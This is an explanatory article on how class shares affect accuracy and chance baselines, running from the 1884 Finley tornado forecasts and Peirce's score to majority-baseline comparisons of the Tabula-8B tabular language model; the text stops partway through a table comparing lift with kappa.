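# Class priors, chance baselines and accuracy in multi-class classification

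## Accuracy, class shares and three meanings of chance

In machine learning and statistics, classification is the task of assigning each example to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labelling a tumour benign or malignant, or a customer review positive, neutral or negative. A classifier is any rule that does this, whether a programmer wrote it or a computer learned it from examples. The usual measure of a classifier is its accuracy, the fraction of examples it classifies correctly. Many modern classifiers rank all the classes, and top-1 accuracy counts only their first choice.

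Accuracy depends heavily on how common each class is, and a rule can score well without using its input. *The Prediction Advantage* (El-Yaniv, Geifman and Wiener, 2017) describes a fictional intern who is fired after reporting a classifier with 97% accuracy. Only one example in a hundred belonged to the rare class, so always predicting the common class would have scored 99%. Published studies have made the same mistake. In the Haberman dataset, a small public dataset on survival after breast cancer surgery, 26.47% of cases belong to the smaller class, so always predicting the larger class gives an error rate of 26.47%. The paper cites nine publications that reported positive results on this dataset for classifiers with error rates near 26.47% or worse.

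The obvious safeguard is to compare an accuracy with "chance", but researchers use that word for at least three numbers, which can differ widely.

### The confusion matrix

Take a problem with three classes, in which 70% of examples belong to class 1, 20% to class 2 and 10% to class 3. These fractions are the class shares, or class priors. The only input is a signal that reads 1, 2 or 3. It matches the true class with probability 0.6 and takes each of the two wrong values with probability 0.2. The simplest classifier follows the signal, predicting whatever class it indicates. On 100 typical examples the outcome looks like this:

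| | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly class 1 | 42 | 14 | 14 | 70 |
| Truly class 2 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| Truly class 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| All | 48 | 28 | 24 | 100 |

This is a confusion matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. The correct answers lie on the diagonal and add up to 42 + 12 + 6 = 60, so the accuracy is 60%. The recall of a class is the fraction of its examples that the classifier labels correctly, which is the diagonal entry divided by the row total. All three classes have a recall of 60%.

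Accuracy is a weighted average of the recalls, in which each class weighs as much as its share:

accuracy = p₁ × recall₁ + p₂ × recall₂ + p₃ × recall₃

where pₖ is the share of class k. Class 1 therefore counts seven times as much as class 3. Balanced accuracy, or macro recall, is the plain average of the same recalls, so every class counts equally however rare it is. (Cohen's kappa, the Matthews correlation coefficient and macro F1 condense the same matrix in other ways.)

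The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two agents. Straube and Krell (2014), in *How to evaluate an agent's behavior to infrequent events?*, consider an agent that recognises 90% of the examples in one class and 70% in the other. When the second class is four times as common as the first, the agent's accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74. An agent that always answers with the more common class scores 0.80. Balanced accuracy reverses the order, giving the first agent 0.80 and the second 0.50, and these values stay the same whatever the class ratio. For problems with more than two classes, Straube and Krell likewise suggest averaging the recalls of all the classes.

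### What a blind guess scores

Suppose someone guesses without looking at the input and names class k with probability qₖ. The guess and the true class are then independent, so both equal k with probability pₖqₖ. Adding over all the classes gives the expected accuracy:

accuracy of a blind guess = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + … = Σ pₖqₖ

The three meanings of chance are three choices of q. Uniform chance means guessing evenly among the K classes, so every qₖ is 1/K. Its expected accuracy is 1/K whatever the class shares, because the shares add up to 1. Proportional chance means guessing each class as often as it occurs, so qₖ = pₖ. Its expected accuracy is Σ pₖ², the sum of the squared shares. The majority baseline means always guessing the most common class, and its accuracy is that class's share.

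They always come in the same order. Proportional chance exceeds uniform chance by Σ (pₖ − 1/K)², a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. To compare proportional chance with the majority baseline, replace one factor pₖ in each term pₖ × pₖ by the largest share. No term shrinks, and the total becomes the largest share itself. So

uniform chance ≤ proportional chance ≤ majority baseline

and all three coincide when the classes are equally common. The replacement works for any q, so no blind guess can beat the majority baseline, a result that El-Yaniv and colleagues prove in the same way. Uniform chance is no floor, however. Someone who always names the rarest class does worse still.

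In the three-class example the sum of squares is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess evenly (uniform chance) | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Guess in proportion to the shares (proportional chance) | 54% | 33.3% |
| Always name class 1 (majority baseline) | 70% | 33.3% |
| Follow the signal | 60% | 60% |

All three versions of chance are in current use. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, equates chance performance with uniformly distributed random predictions. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026), which pools accuracies from many studies of satellite images, uses proportional chance as its benchmark. This benchmark is 0.5 for two equal classes, 0.1 for ten equal classes and 0.82 for two classes at odds of 9 to 1. In the last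 case the majority baseline is 0.90, so a model with an accuracy of 0.85 would exceed the benchmark but be less accurate than always predicting the larger class.

Guessing classes in proportion to their shares never beats always naming the most common class. Goodman and Kruskal (1979), in *Measures of Association for Cross Classifications*, a reprint of papers that began in 1954, give a reason to do it anyway: proportional guesses reproduce the make-up of the population, while the most accurate guesses may all fall in one class. This matters to someone who wants to reconstruct a distribution, but much less to someone asking whether a classifier is worth having.

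The last column of the table is the same for every blind guess. Someone who names class k with probability qₖ gets a fraction qₖ of the true class-k examples right, so the recall of class k is qₖ. The K recalls add up to 1, so their average is 1/K. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024) calls this property strict chance correction, meaning that every random classifier gets the same score, which depends only on the number of classes.

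Gerrity, Treuting and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal Decoding of Decisions in Multidimensional Feature Space*, chose balanced accuracy for this reason. They were predicting a monkey's choices from recordings of its brain, and the most common label was far more frequent than the rest. Under plain accuracy, the decoder's apparent improvement over chance depended on whether they compared it with a majority guesser or a proportional one. Under balanced accuracy, both guessers get the same score. Gerrity and colleagues also rescaled the result so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, whatever the value of K. On that scale, following the signal in the three-class example scores (0.6 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.4.

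### An informative signal that cannot raise accuracy

Following the signal gives 60% accuracy, ten points below the majority baseline of 70%, so its lift (accuracy minus the majority baseline) is −10 points. No other way of using the signal does better than 70%.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class once the signal is known, which here means dividing each entry in the confusion matrix by its column total. Of the 28 examples in which the signal is 2, 14 belong to class 1, 12 to class 2 and 2 to class 3, so class 1 has a probability of 50% and class 2 has 43%. When the signal is 3, the probabilities of classes 1, 2 and 3 are 58%, 17% and 25%. When it is 1, class 1 has a probability of 87.5%. Class 1 is the most probable class for every signal, so the most accurate classifier always answers "class 1" and gets 42 + 14 + 14 = 70 out of 100 right.

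Before the signal arrives, the odds of class 2 against class 1 are 2 to 7. A reading of 2 is three times as likely under class 2 as under class 1 (0.6 against 0.2), so it raises the odds to 6 to 7, and class 1 is still more likely. If the signal were right more than 7 times in 11, about 64% of the time, a reading of 2 would make class 2 more likely than class 1, and the best achievable accuracy would rise above 70%. For a reading of 3 to favor class 3 over class 1, the signal would have to be right more than 7 times in 9. Until the signal passes the first threshold, improving it leaves the best achievable accuracy at 70%.

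*Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* traces this kind of problem to the thresholds implicit in accuracy. A tiny change in a predicted probability changes the number of correct predictions by one if it crosses the threshold, while a large change that stays on one side has no effect. In the three-class example, the signal moves the probability of class 1 from 50% to 87.5%, but class 1 remains the most probable class throughout.

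The signal does carry information about the class, which measures other than accuracy can detect. *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* (Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier, 2024) studies whether a computer system leaks secrets through things an outsider can observe, such as its network messages. It compares the best possible predictor that sees the observations with the best predictor that always gives the same answer. In the three-class example, the two have the same accuracy, so a security test that checked only accuracy would miss the leak. Log-loss penalises a predictor according to the probability it gave to the true class. The gap in log-loss between the two predictors equals the mutual information between signal and class, the standard measure of how much one reveals about the other. Here it is 0.146 bits, about an eighth of the 1.157 bits of uncertainty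 about the class.

Statisticians have argued about the same gap for decades. Goodman and Kruskal's lambda assumes a guesser who always gives the most probable answer, and measures the fraction of errors that the guesser avoids by knowing the input. In the three-class example the guesser makes 30 errors with or without the signal, so lambda is 0. Kvålseth (2018), in *Measuring association between nominal categorical variables*, calls this a widely recognised limitation and proposes a modified coefficient. Goodman and Kruskal anticipated this and did not regard it as a defect. They argued that lambda measures help with prediction, so it should be zero when there is no help, even if the two variables are related in some other sense. They also offered another measure, tau, which assumes proportional guessing and is zero only when the variables are independent. The signal raises the accuracy of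 proportional guessing from 54% to 59.8%, so tau is 0.126.

El-Yaniv and colleagues are stricter than Goodman and Kruskal. They define prediction advantage as 1 minus the ratio of a classifier's error to the error of the best constant answer, and they call any classifier with a negative value meaningless, since the constant answer would do better. Following the signal has a prediction advantage of 1 − 0.40/0.30, or about −0.33. Their judgment is right for someone who wants the fewest errors, but wrong if it means that the classifier has picked up nothing real, because the signal's prediction advantage is +0.126 when computed with log-loss for a predictor that reports the correct probabilities.

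The value of the signal also depends on how serious each mistake is. Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, shows that naming the most probable class is best only when all errors are equally bad. If missing a case of class 3 is more than two and a third times as bad as any other error, the best answer to a reading of 3 is "class 3", which makes the signal useful. Class-balanced training has a related effect. It weights the training examples so that every class counts equally, and with equal weights the best rule in this example is to follow the signal.

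So a model that only matches the majority baseline may have used all the information in its input, and a model below the baseline may still have learned a lot. But neither result proves that the model learned anything. Someone who ignores the signal and guesses class 1 in 80% of cases and class 2 in the rest scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60%, the same accuracy as following the signal. Balanced accuracy is 33.3% for this guessing and 60% for following the signal.

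Real results often sit in this ambiguous zone. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Inferring Dietary Behavior Change Receptivity from Egocentric Images* (2026) describes a model that looks at pictures of where people eat, taken from the eater's point of view, and predicts their answers to six questions on a five-point scale. Its average accuracy is 40.1%, against 34.0% for the commonest answer and 20.5% for a random guesser. On two questions, though, the model beats the random guesser and loses to the commonest answer:

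| Question | Random guess | Commonest answer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1% | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 22.5% | 39.3% | 30.0% |

For the reasons above, these results don't establish that the pictures contain nothing about questions 1 and 4. There may also be too few test examples to support any conclusion. All six of the model's accuracies are whole multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 test examples per question, while the baseline figures fit a set of 173. If so, the deficit on question 1 is roughly one answer, and the model and the baselines were not measured on the same set of examples.

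### When examples come in groups

The majority baseline assumes that a guesser knows only the overall class shares. Often a blind guesser also knows something about the example, such as which person or recording session it came from, and can name the most common class for that person or session instead of the most common class overall.

Guessing the most common class in each group is at least as accurate as always guessing the most common class overall, when the class shares come from the same examples that the guesser is tested on. Within any group, the group's most common class is at least as frequent as the overall most common class, so guessing it gets at least as many answers right in each group and therefore in total. The two baselines are equal only if one class is the most common, or ties for it, in every group.

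Suppose the 100 examples in the three-class problem come from two people. Anna contributes 80, of which 66 belong to class 1, 6 to class 2 and 8 to class 3. Ben contributes 20, split 4, 14 and 2. The overall shares are still 70/20/10. Guessing "class 1" for Anna and "class 2" for Ben gets 66 + 14 = 80 right, ten points more than the pooled baseline. A model that recognises Ben from his data can gain those ten points without telling his examples apart.

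Goodman and Kruskal give an example from an old survey of 6,800 men in Baden. Fair was the most common hair colour, so guessing "fair" for every man is right 41.6% of the time. Guessing "fair" for men with blue eyes and "brown" for the rest is right 52.8% of the time.

In medicine the difference between the two baselines has misled a whole line of research, according to DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*. They trained models to predict from a phone's location data whether its owner was having a stressful or a happy day. The models did much better than guessing the most common state in the population. They did no better than guessing each person's own most common state:

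| Task | Error of personal baseline | Error of model |
|---|---|---|
| Stress, 15 students | 29.19% | 29.09% |
| Happiness, 31 university affiliates and relatives | 16.51% | 18.67% |
| Stress, 31 university affiliates and relatives | 25.17% | 23.35% |

None of the improvements was statistically significant. People vary less from day to day than they differ from one another, so a model can score well just by identifying who is usually stressed. DeMasi and colleagues then reviewed the literature on predicting mood and stress from sensors, and found that about 77% of studies did not compare their results with a personal baseline.

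*Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* reports a similar pattern in seven datasets from health apps. Simple forecasts based on a user's own history, such as repeating the last answer or averaging earlier answers, beat forecasts that pooled all users, and sometimes matched or beat machine learning models. The same caution applies to brain recordings. In *Implicit Behavioral Decoding from Next-Step Spike Forecasts at Population Scale* (2026), the most common of 16 classes makes up 26.1% of test trials pooled over 39 recording sessions. Guessing the most common class in each session would therefore give an overall accuracy of at least 26.1%.

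The personal baseline is fair only if the system will have the person's history. For a new patient with no history, that patient's most common state is unknown, so the pooled baseline is the right comparison.

### Choosing the commonest class

A baseline is a classifier, so it should follow the same rules as the model it is compared with. The model learns from training data and is then tested on examples whose labels are hidden. The baseline should likewise find the most common class in the training data and predict it for every test example. Choosing the most common class from the test labels instead would use information that is hidden from the model.

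This hardly matters with large test sets, but it inflates the baseline with small ones. If a person's stress on any given day is a coin flip, a state chosen in advance will be right half the time. Picking the more frequent state after 30 days will be right on 57% of those days on average, and after only ten days, on 62%. The inflation is greatest for group baselines, because splitting the data into groups makes every count smaller. Part of the advantage of a per-person baseline can therefore be an artefact of choosing it after the fact. If the choice is made on training data, a group baseline can even fall below the pooled one when some groups have too few training examples to identify their true most common class.

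DeMasi and colleagues computed their personal baselines over the entire dataset but tested each model on observations it had not seen, which favours the baseline. The advantage is probably slight, since every participant had at least 30 days of data and most had a clear usual state, which a short sample would reveal. It could still account for a gap of a point or two.

Training data must also resemble test data. If the most common class differs between them, the baseline's test accuracy falls below the share of the largest class in the test set, and a model may beat the baseline for that reason alone. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* recommends that both sets reflect the class shares in the population, with weighting where necessary.

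Choosing the majority class from the training data fails badly in leave-one-out testing, a common procedure when data are scarce. Researchers train on all examples but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every example has been tested. If the data cover 15 stressed days and 15 relaxed ones, leaving out a stressed day leaves 14 stressed days and 15 relaxed ones, so the majority rule wrongly predicts "relaxed". Leaving out a relaxed day produces the opposite error. The baseline therefore scores 0%, while flipping a coin would score 50% on average.

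Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that the same effect occurs in trained models, because their predictions also shift towards the average of their training labels. They ran logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, on purely random data and measured how often it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one. The score averaged 23%, when it should have been 50%. To correct this, they also removed a random training example from the class opposite to that of the left-out example each time, so that the class shares in the training set stayed constant. The score on random data then returned to about 50%.

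## The tornado forecasts of 1884 that scored below never forecasting a tornado

Meteorologists ran into the same problem in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. From March to May he used the morning and afternoon weather maps to state, for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, whether conditions over the next eight or sixteen hours favoured a tornado. According to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, he claimed an overall accuracy of 95.6% to 98.6%, depending on the time and district. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode, adds up all the forecasts:

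| | Forecast "tornado" | Forecast "no tornado" | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| No tornado | 72 | 2,680 | 2,752 |
| All | 100 | 2,703 | 2,803 |

The accuracy of Finley's forecasts is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley's paper, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%. Finley's lift was therefore −1.6 points. A month before Gilbert, a letter in *Science* signed only "G" had made the same point about "an ignoramus in tornado studies". *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) suggests that Gilbert may have written it.

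Finley's entire shortfall against never forecasting a tornado comes from the 100 occasions on which he forecast one. On those occasions he gained 28 correct answers and lost 72, a net loss of 44. Forecasting a rare event raises accuracy only if the forecasts come true more than half the time. Finley's did so in only one of his four sets, the eight-hour forecasts for May, when eight out of ten tornado forecasts came true.

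### Gilbert's ratio

Gilbert objected that Finley had treated forecasts of a rare event and of a common one as equally difficult. His first remedy was to drop the 2,680 correct "no tornado" forecasts and divide the hits by the number of occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado, or one occurred, or both:

28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 22.8%

Meteorologists still use this ratio, under the names threat score and critical success index. It gives no credit for correct forecasts of no tornado, but Gilbert saw that it still depends on how common the event is. If "no tornado" is treated as the event, the same forecasts score 2,680 / (2,680 + 72 + 23) = 96.6%. Blind guesses also get different scores. Always forecasting a tornado scores 1.8%, and never forecasting one scores 0.

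So Gilbert also corrected for hits that occur by chance. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 of them would have coincided with a tornado. Subtracting 1.8 from the numerator and denominator of the ratio gives 26.2 / 121.2, or 0.216. The corrected ratio is the same whether "tornado" or "no tornado" is treated as the event.

### Peirce's score

In November 1884 the philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure. He imagined that an infallible witness answers a fraction i of the questions, while an ignorant one answers the rest and says "tornado" a fraction j of the time, whatever the weather. The hit rate is the fraction of tornadoes that the forecaster predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of tornado-free occasions on which he predicted one. For Peirce's pair of witnesses these are

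hit rate = i + (1 − i)j

false-alarm rate = (1 − i)j

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate leaves i, which is Peirce's score. Finley's hit rate was 28/51 = 0.549 and his false-alarm rate was 72/2,752 = 0.026, so his score was 0.523. On average, an infallible witness answering 52% of the questions and an ignorant one answering the rest, saying "tornado" about 5% of the time, would produce Finley's table.

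The witnesses are imaginary, and a score of 0.52 doesn't mean that half of Finley's warnings came true. Only 28% did. (The other 72% is the false-alarm *ratio*, which divides the false alarms by the number of warnings. The false-alarm *rate* divides them by the number of tornado-free occasions.)

Other fields later reinvented the score. Beh notes that it is the same as the J index that Youden published in 1950 for diagnosing disease. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, calls it informedness and defines it as the probability that a prediction is informed rather than a guess. Powers derives it from betting at fair odds, where someone who guesses breaks even in the long run and someone who always knows the answer always wins.

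Informedness is also balanced accuracy on another scale. The hit rate is the recall of the tornado class, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the recall of the other class. Therefore

J = recall₁ − (1 − recall₂) = recall₁ + recall₂ − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

Finley's recall was 0.549 for tornadoes and 0.974 for non-tornadoes, so his balanced accuracy was 0.761 and J is again 0.523. Any blind guess has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so its J is 0.

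The mathematician M. H. Doolittle added two more scores. His 1885 score is the square of what is now called the Matthews correlation coefficient, and his 1888 score is the two-class form of Cohen's kappa, which meteorologists call the Heidke score.

### Hits against false alarms

Gilbert's and Peirce's scores both show that Finley had some skill, but they sometimes differ on when he was most skilful. The table below splits his results by period. The scores come from Beh, and the baselines are calculated from Finley's counts.

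| Period | Tornado forecasts that came true | Accuracy | Always "no tornado" | Gilbert's first ratio | Peirce's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8-hour | 6 of 43 | 94.3% | 98.3% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| April, 8-hour | 11 of 25 | 98.2% | 98.5% | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| May, 8-hour | 8 of 10 | 98.6% | 97.5% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| May, 16-hour | 3 of 22 | 95.2% | 98.1% | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Accuracy and Gilbert's ratio put the eight-hour forecasts for May first, while Peirce's score puts April first. There were 14 tornadoes in each of these two sets. In April Finley caught three more of them than in May, at the price of twelve more false alarms. Whether that was an improvement depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed tornado. (With so few tornadoes the ranking is also fragile, since one more hit would raise Peirce's score by about 0.07.)

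Each measure implies a relative weight for missed tornadoes and false alarms. Accuracy weights them equally, so a forecaster maximizing it should forecast a tornado only when its probability exceeds 50%. In Peirce's score, over the whole season, each hit adds 1/51 and each false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so one hit offsets about 54 false alarms. A forecaster maximizing this score should forecast a tornado whenever its probability exceeds 51/2,803, or 1.8%, which is the average frequency of tornadoes. This would produce a great many warnings, and 54 to 1 is not necessarily the right ratio for the people who receive them.

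Finley's forecasts did carry information, since a tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts but only 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts. As in the three-class example, though, the most common class was still more likely after a warning, so no way of using his forecasts would have been more accurate over the season than always predicting "no tornado".

Finley's forecasts could still be more useful than never forecasting a tornado, despite their lower accuracy. If a false alarm loses one unit, because people stop work and take shelter for nothing, and a correct warning saves B units, acting on his forecasts gains 28B − 72. This is better than never taking shelter if B is more than about 2.6. Taking shelter on every occasion gains 51B − 2,752, which is better still only if B is more than about 117. Between those values, a very wide range, acting on Finley's forecasts was the best of these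 three choices. Murphy credits Peirce with possibly the first formula for the profit from a weather forecast, and quotes an 1890 paper by Nichols, who argued that a probability too low for an ordinary forecast can justify a tornado warning.

### What the forecaster knew already

A Peirce score above 0 shows that a forecaster did better than blind guessing, but the forecaster may know only where tornadoes usually strike. Suppose nine of the 18 districts had 80% of the tornadoes. Someone who always forecast a tornado in those nine and never elsewhere would have a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.49, which gives a Peirce score of about 0.31. The problem of grouped examples arises here too, but the majority baseline would not reveal it if "no tornado" is the most common outcome in every district.

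George Curtis of the Signal Service raised this objection in 1887, arguing that the hits expected by chance in Gilbert's formula should be calculated separately for each district, because tornadoes are more frequent in some than in others. Hazen added in *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, published the same year, that most tornadoes occur on perhaps 50 especially favourable days. The pooled table cannot show how much of Finley's 0.52 came from knowing the places and the season, and how much from reading that day's weather map.

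Hazen also complained about what counted as an error. A tornado that struck five miles outside the district Finley had named counted as both a false alarm and a miss. By Gilbert's ratio, Finley's forecasts for June 1885 scored 8 out of 53, or 15%. When Hazen gave partial credit for near misses and included other destructive storms at reduced weight, the score rose to 49%. He chose the weights as a working assumption, but the size of the change shows how much the score depended on the definition of a hit.

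### Equitability

In 1992 the meteorologists Gandin and Murphy turned the lesson of 1884 into a formal requirement, which they called equitability. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010), in *Equitability Revisited*, split it into two conditions:

1. All random forecasts, including those that always give the same answer, have the same expected score.
2. The score is a weighted sum of the entries in the table, with weights that may depend on how common the event is but not on the forecasts.

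Hogan and colleagues regard the first condition as the essential one. If two blind guessers can get different scores, a forecaster with a little skill can rank below a guesser with none, as Finley did when his forecasts were scored by accuracy.

For two classes, Peirce's score is the only one that meets both conditions and runs from 0 for no skill to 1 for perfection. If p is the share of the rare class, a correct forecast of the event earns (1 − p)/p points, a correct forecast of its absence earns p/(1 − p), and either kind of error loses one point. For Finley's forecasts, a correct "tornado" earns 54 points and a correct "no tornado" earns 0.0185, so a correct "tornado" counts about 2,900 times as much. His total is 1,466 points over 2,803 forecasts, or 0.523 per forecast. Someone who always forecasts "no tornado" earns 51 points for the correct forecasts and loses 51 for the missed tornadoes,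 for a total of 0.

Gilbert's corrected ratio is now widely known as the equitable threat score, but Hogan and colleagues show that it fails both conditions. Suppose two of four days are rainy, and someone picks two days at random and forecasts rain for those. Both picks are right with probability 1/6, which scores 1, and both are wrong with probability 1/6, which scores −1/3. Otherwise the score is 0. Guessing therefore scores 0.11 on average, though this bias falls below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 forecasts.

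### More than two categories

Peirce wrote that he had a solution for more than two alternatives, which required a value for each kind of mistake, but he didn't say what the solution was. Doolittle doubted that any single number could be an adequate score.

Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2010), in *A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in numerical weather prediction*, state the equitability conditions for any number of categories. A perfect forecast scores 1, and always forecasting the same category scores 0, whichever category it is. Random forecasts then also score 0 on average, because forecasting at random amounts to switching between constant forecasts.

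Rescaled balanced accuracy satisfies these conditions. With K classes, a correct answer in class k gains (1 − pₖ) / ((K − 1)pₖ) points and every error loses 1/(K − 1). In the three-class example, with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, a correct answer gains 0.21 points in class 1, 2 points in class 2 and 4.5 points in class 3, and an error loses half a point. Over 100 examples, always answering "class 1" gains 15 points and loses 15, for a total of zero. Following the signal gains 60 and loses 20, for a total of 40 points, or 0.40 per example, as before.

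With more than two classes, though, this is no longer the only equitable score. DTC's *Multicategorical Skill Scores*, an American guide to checking forecasts, includes another extension of Peirce's score. It takes the accuracy, subtracts what a blind guesser would score by naming each class as often as the forecaster did, and divides by 1 minus proportional chance. The two extensions can disagree:

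| Classifier | Accuracy | Rescaled balanced accuracy | Multi-category Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names class 1 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the signal | 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Finds all of class 2, calls the rest class 1 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Finds all of class 3, calls the rest class 1 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both scores give more credit for correct answers in rare classes. A correct answer in class 3 counts 21 times as much as one in class 1 under rescaled balanced accuracy, and three times as much under the multi-category Peirce score. Equitability determines the score for blind guessing, but not how much more a rare class should count than a common one.

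If the classes have an order, such as dry, light rain and heavy rain, it also makes sense to penalise small errors less than large ones. The Gerrity score in the DTC guide (a different measure from the one in the brain study by Gerrity and colleagues) does this. With the same 70/20/10 shares, a correct forecast earns 5.7 points for heavy rain and 0.27 for a dry day. When heavy rain falls, a forecast of light rain earns 0.67 points and a forecast of a dry day loses one point.

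Rodwell and colleagues, at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, designed their own equitable score for these three categories to average results from very different climates. In Formosa, Argentina, 80% of May days are dry, compared with 10% of July days in Baoshan, China. Always forecasting "dry" would be 80% accurate in Formosa and 10% accurate in Baoshan, but it scores 0 in both on an equitable scale. By their measure, the centre's rain forecasts outside the tropics improved by about two days over 14 years, at lead times of three to nine days.

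## Language models on tables, with high accuracy and little gain over the commonest class

A weather centre that averages its scores over dry and wet climates has to account for their different class shares. Machine-learning benchmarks also average over very different datasets, sometimes hundreds of them, and many average plain accuracy without adjusting for class shares.

One such benchmark tested Tabula-8B, a language model that predicts one column of a table from the others. Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) built it by further training Llama 3-8B, an openly available text model, on tables from a collection of about 4 million (*Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*). They turn each row into text ("The precipitation is 1.0") and add a question and the list of possible answers. The prompt can also include a few rows with their answers, called shots.

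Across 329 datasets, Tabula-8B's reported accuracy with no examples was 17 points above random guessing, meaning uniform chance. With 1 to 32 examples, its reported accuracy was 5 to 15 points higher than that of XGBoost and TabPFN, two leading methods for tables, trained on the same number of examples. In the three-class example, always answering "class 1" scores 37 points above uniform chance, so class shares alone can produce a 17-point margin.

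### Tabula-8B against the majority baseline

*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) compared Tabula-8B with a baseline that always predicts the most common class in each test set. On 165 Kaggle datasets, the model's mean four-shot accuracy was 63.4%, against 48.7% for the baseline. It did no better than the baseline on 65 of the datasets.

The results differ sharply between three types of task. Binary tasks have two classes, and categorical tasks have more. In quartile tasks, the model predicts which quarter of the distribution a number, such as a price, falls in.

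| Task type | Datasets | Mean lift | Median lift | Datasets without positive lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 64 | 2.7 points | 2.5 points | 30 |
| Categorical | 55 | 10.9 points | −0.3 points | 30 |
| Quartile | 46 | 35.6 points | 32.6 points | 5 |

Tabula-8B averaged 63.5% accuracy on the binary and categorical datasets together, and the published averages imply about 63% on the quartile datasets. The baselines were about 57% and 27% respectively, so the lift was much larger on the quartile datasets even though accuracy was almost the same. Quartile tasks make up 28% of the datasets and contribute 68% of the total lift.

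Gorla and Puduppully also checked five earlier papers on language models for tables and found that none included a majority baseline. The omission matters most for UniPredict, a 2023 model whose developers reported only accuracy, averaged over 169 datasets, and claimed that it beat XGBoost by 2.2%. It matters less for TabLLM, whose developers used AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A model that always gives the same answer has an AUC of 0.5, regardless of how common each class is.

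One of Gorla and Puduppully's own comparisons has the same problem. To test whether training on tables had helped, they trained Llama 3-8B on 50,000 general instructions without tables and called the result Alpaca. On the binary and categorical datasets, Alpaca averaged 58.6%, which they describe as recovering 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. But always predicting the most common class would recover about 90%. Alpaca's lift over that baseline was 1.6 points and Tabula-8B's was 6.5, so instruction training recovered only about a quarter of the gain.

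A negative lift can also come from a failure to follow the answer format. The original Llama 3-8B scored 0.1% on a weather dataset where the most common class makes up 43.8% of examples. Random guessing from the list of answers would score far higher, so the model was probably writing answers that weren't on the list. After instruction training, it scored 60.4% on the same data.

### What the quartile result is worth

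Positive lift shows that a model does more than name the most common class, but not how it finds the answers. Many of the best quartile results come from stock and cryptocurrency prices, where the task is to place a day's closing price in the right quartile. The input includes the day's opening, highest and lowest prices, and an "adjusted" closing price that is usually almost identical to the actual one. Gorla and Puduppully also found test rows from several of these datasets, answers included, in the tables used to train Tabula-8B.

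To measure the effect, they trained Alpaca on 10,000 practice questions in quartile format, taken from 20 of the quartile datasets, and tested it on the other 26. On 12 stock and financial datasets, the mean lift was 66.1 points for Tabula-8B and 48.2 for Alpaca. On the other 14, it was 6.5 for Tabula-8B and 6.7 for Alpaca. Tabula-8B's advantage was confined to the kind of data where they had documented leaks. Even there, Alpaca achieved about 73% of Tabula-8B's lift after training on general instructions and practice questions, without Tabula-8B's collection of tables.

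However, those 14 datasets may not represent quartile tasks in general. The published averages imply that Tabula-8B's mean lift was about 38 points on the 20 datasets set aside for practice. Only two of those contain market prices (gold, and shares in the games company Roblox), and the rest cover subjects such as insurance charges, earthquakes and exam marks. Some of them may also have leaks or shortcuts, but the search for leaks covered only the datasets with the highest accuracy. The fall to 6.5 points therefore applies only to the 14 datasets, and the reason for the high lift on the others is unknown.

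### Why lift and kappa disagree

Gorla and Puduppully report Cohen's kappa alongside lift, and the two sometimes point in opposite directions:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Majority baseline | Lift | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke prediction | 94.9% | 94.9% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Space missions | 90.4% | 90.3% | +0.001 | 0.242 |
| Bank loans | 87.7% | 91.9% | −0.042 | 0.105 |
| Uber journeys | 84.5% | 93.2% | −0.087 | 0.167 |

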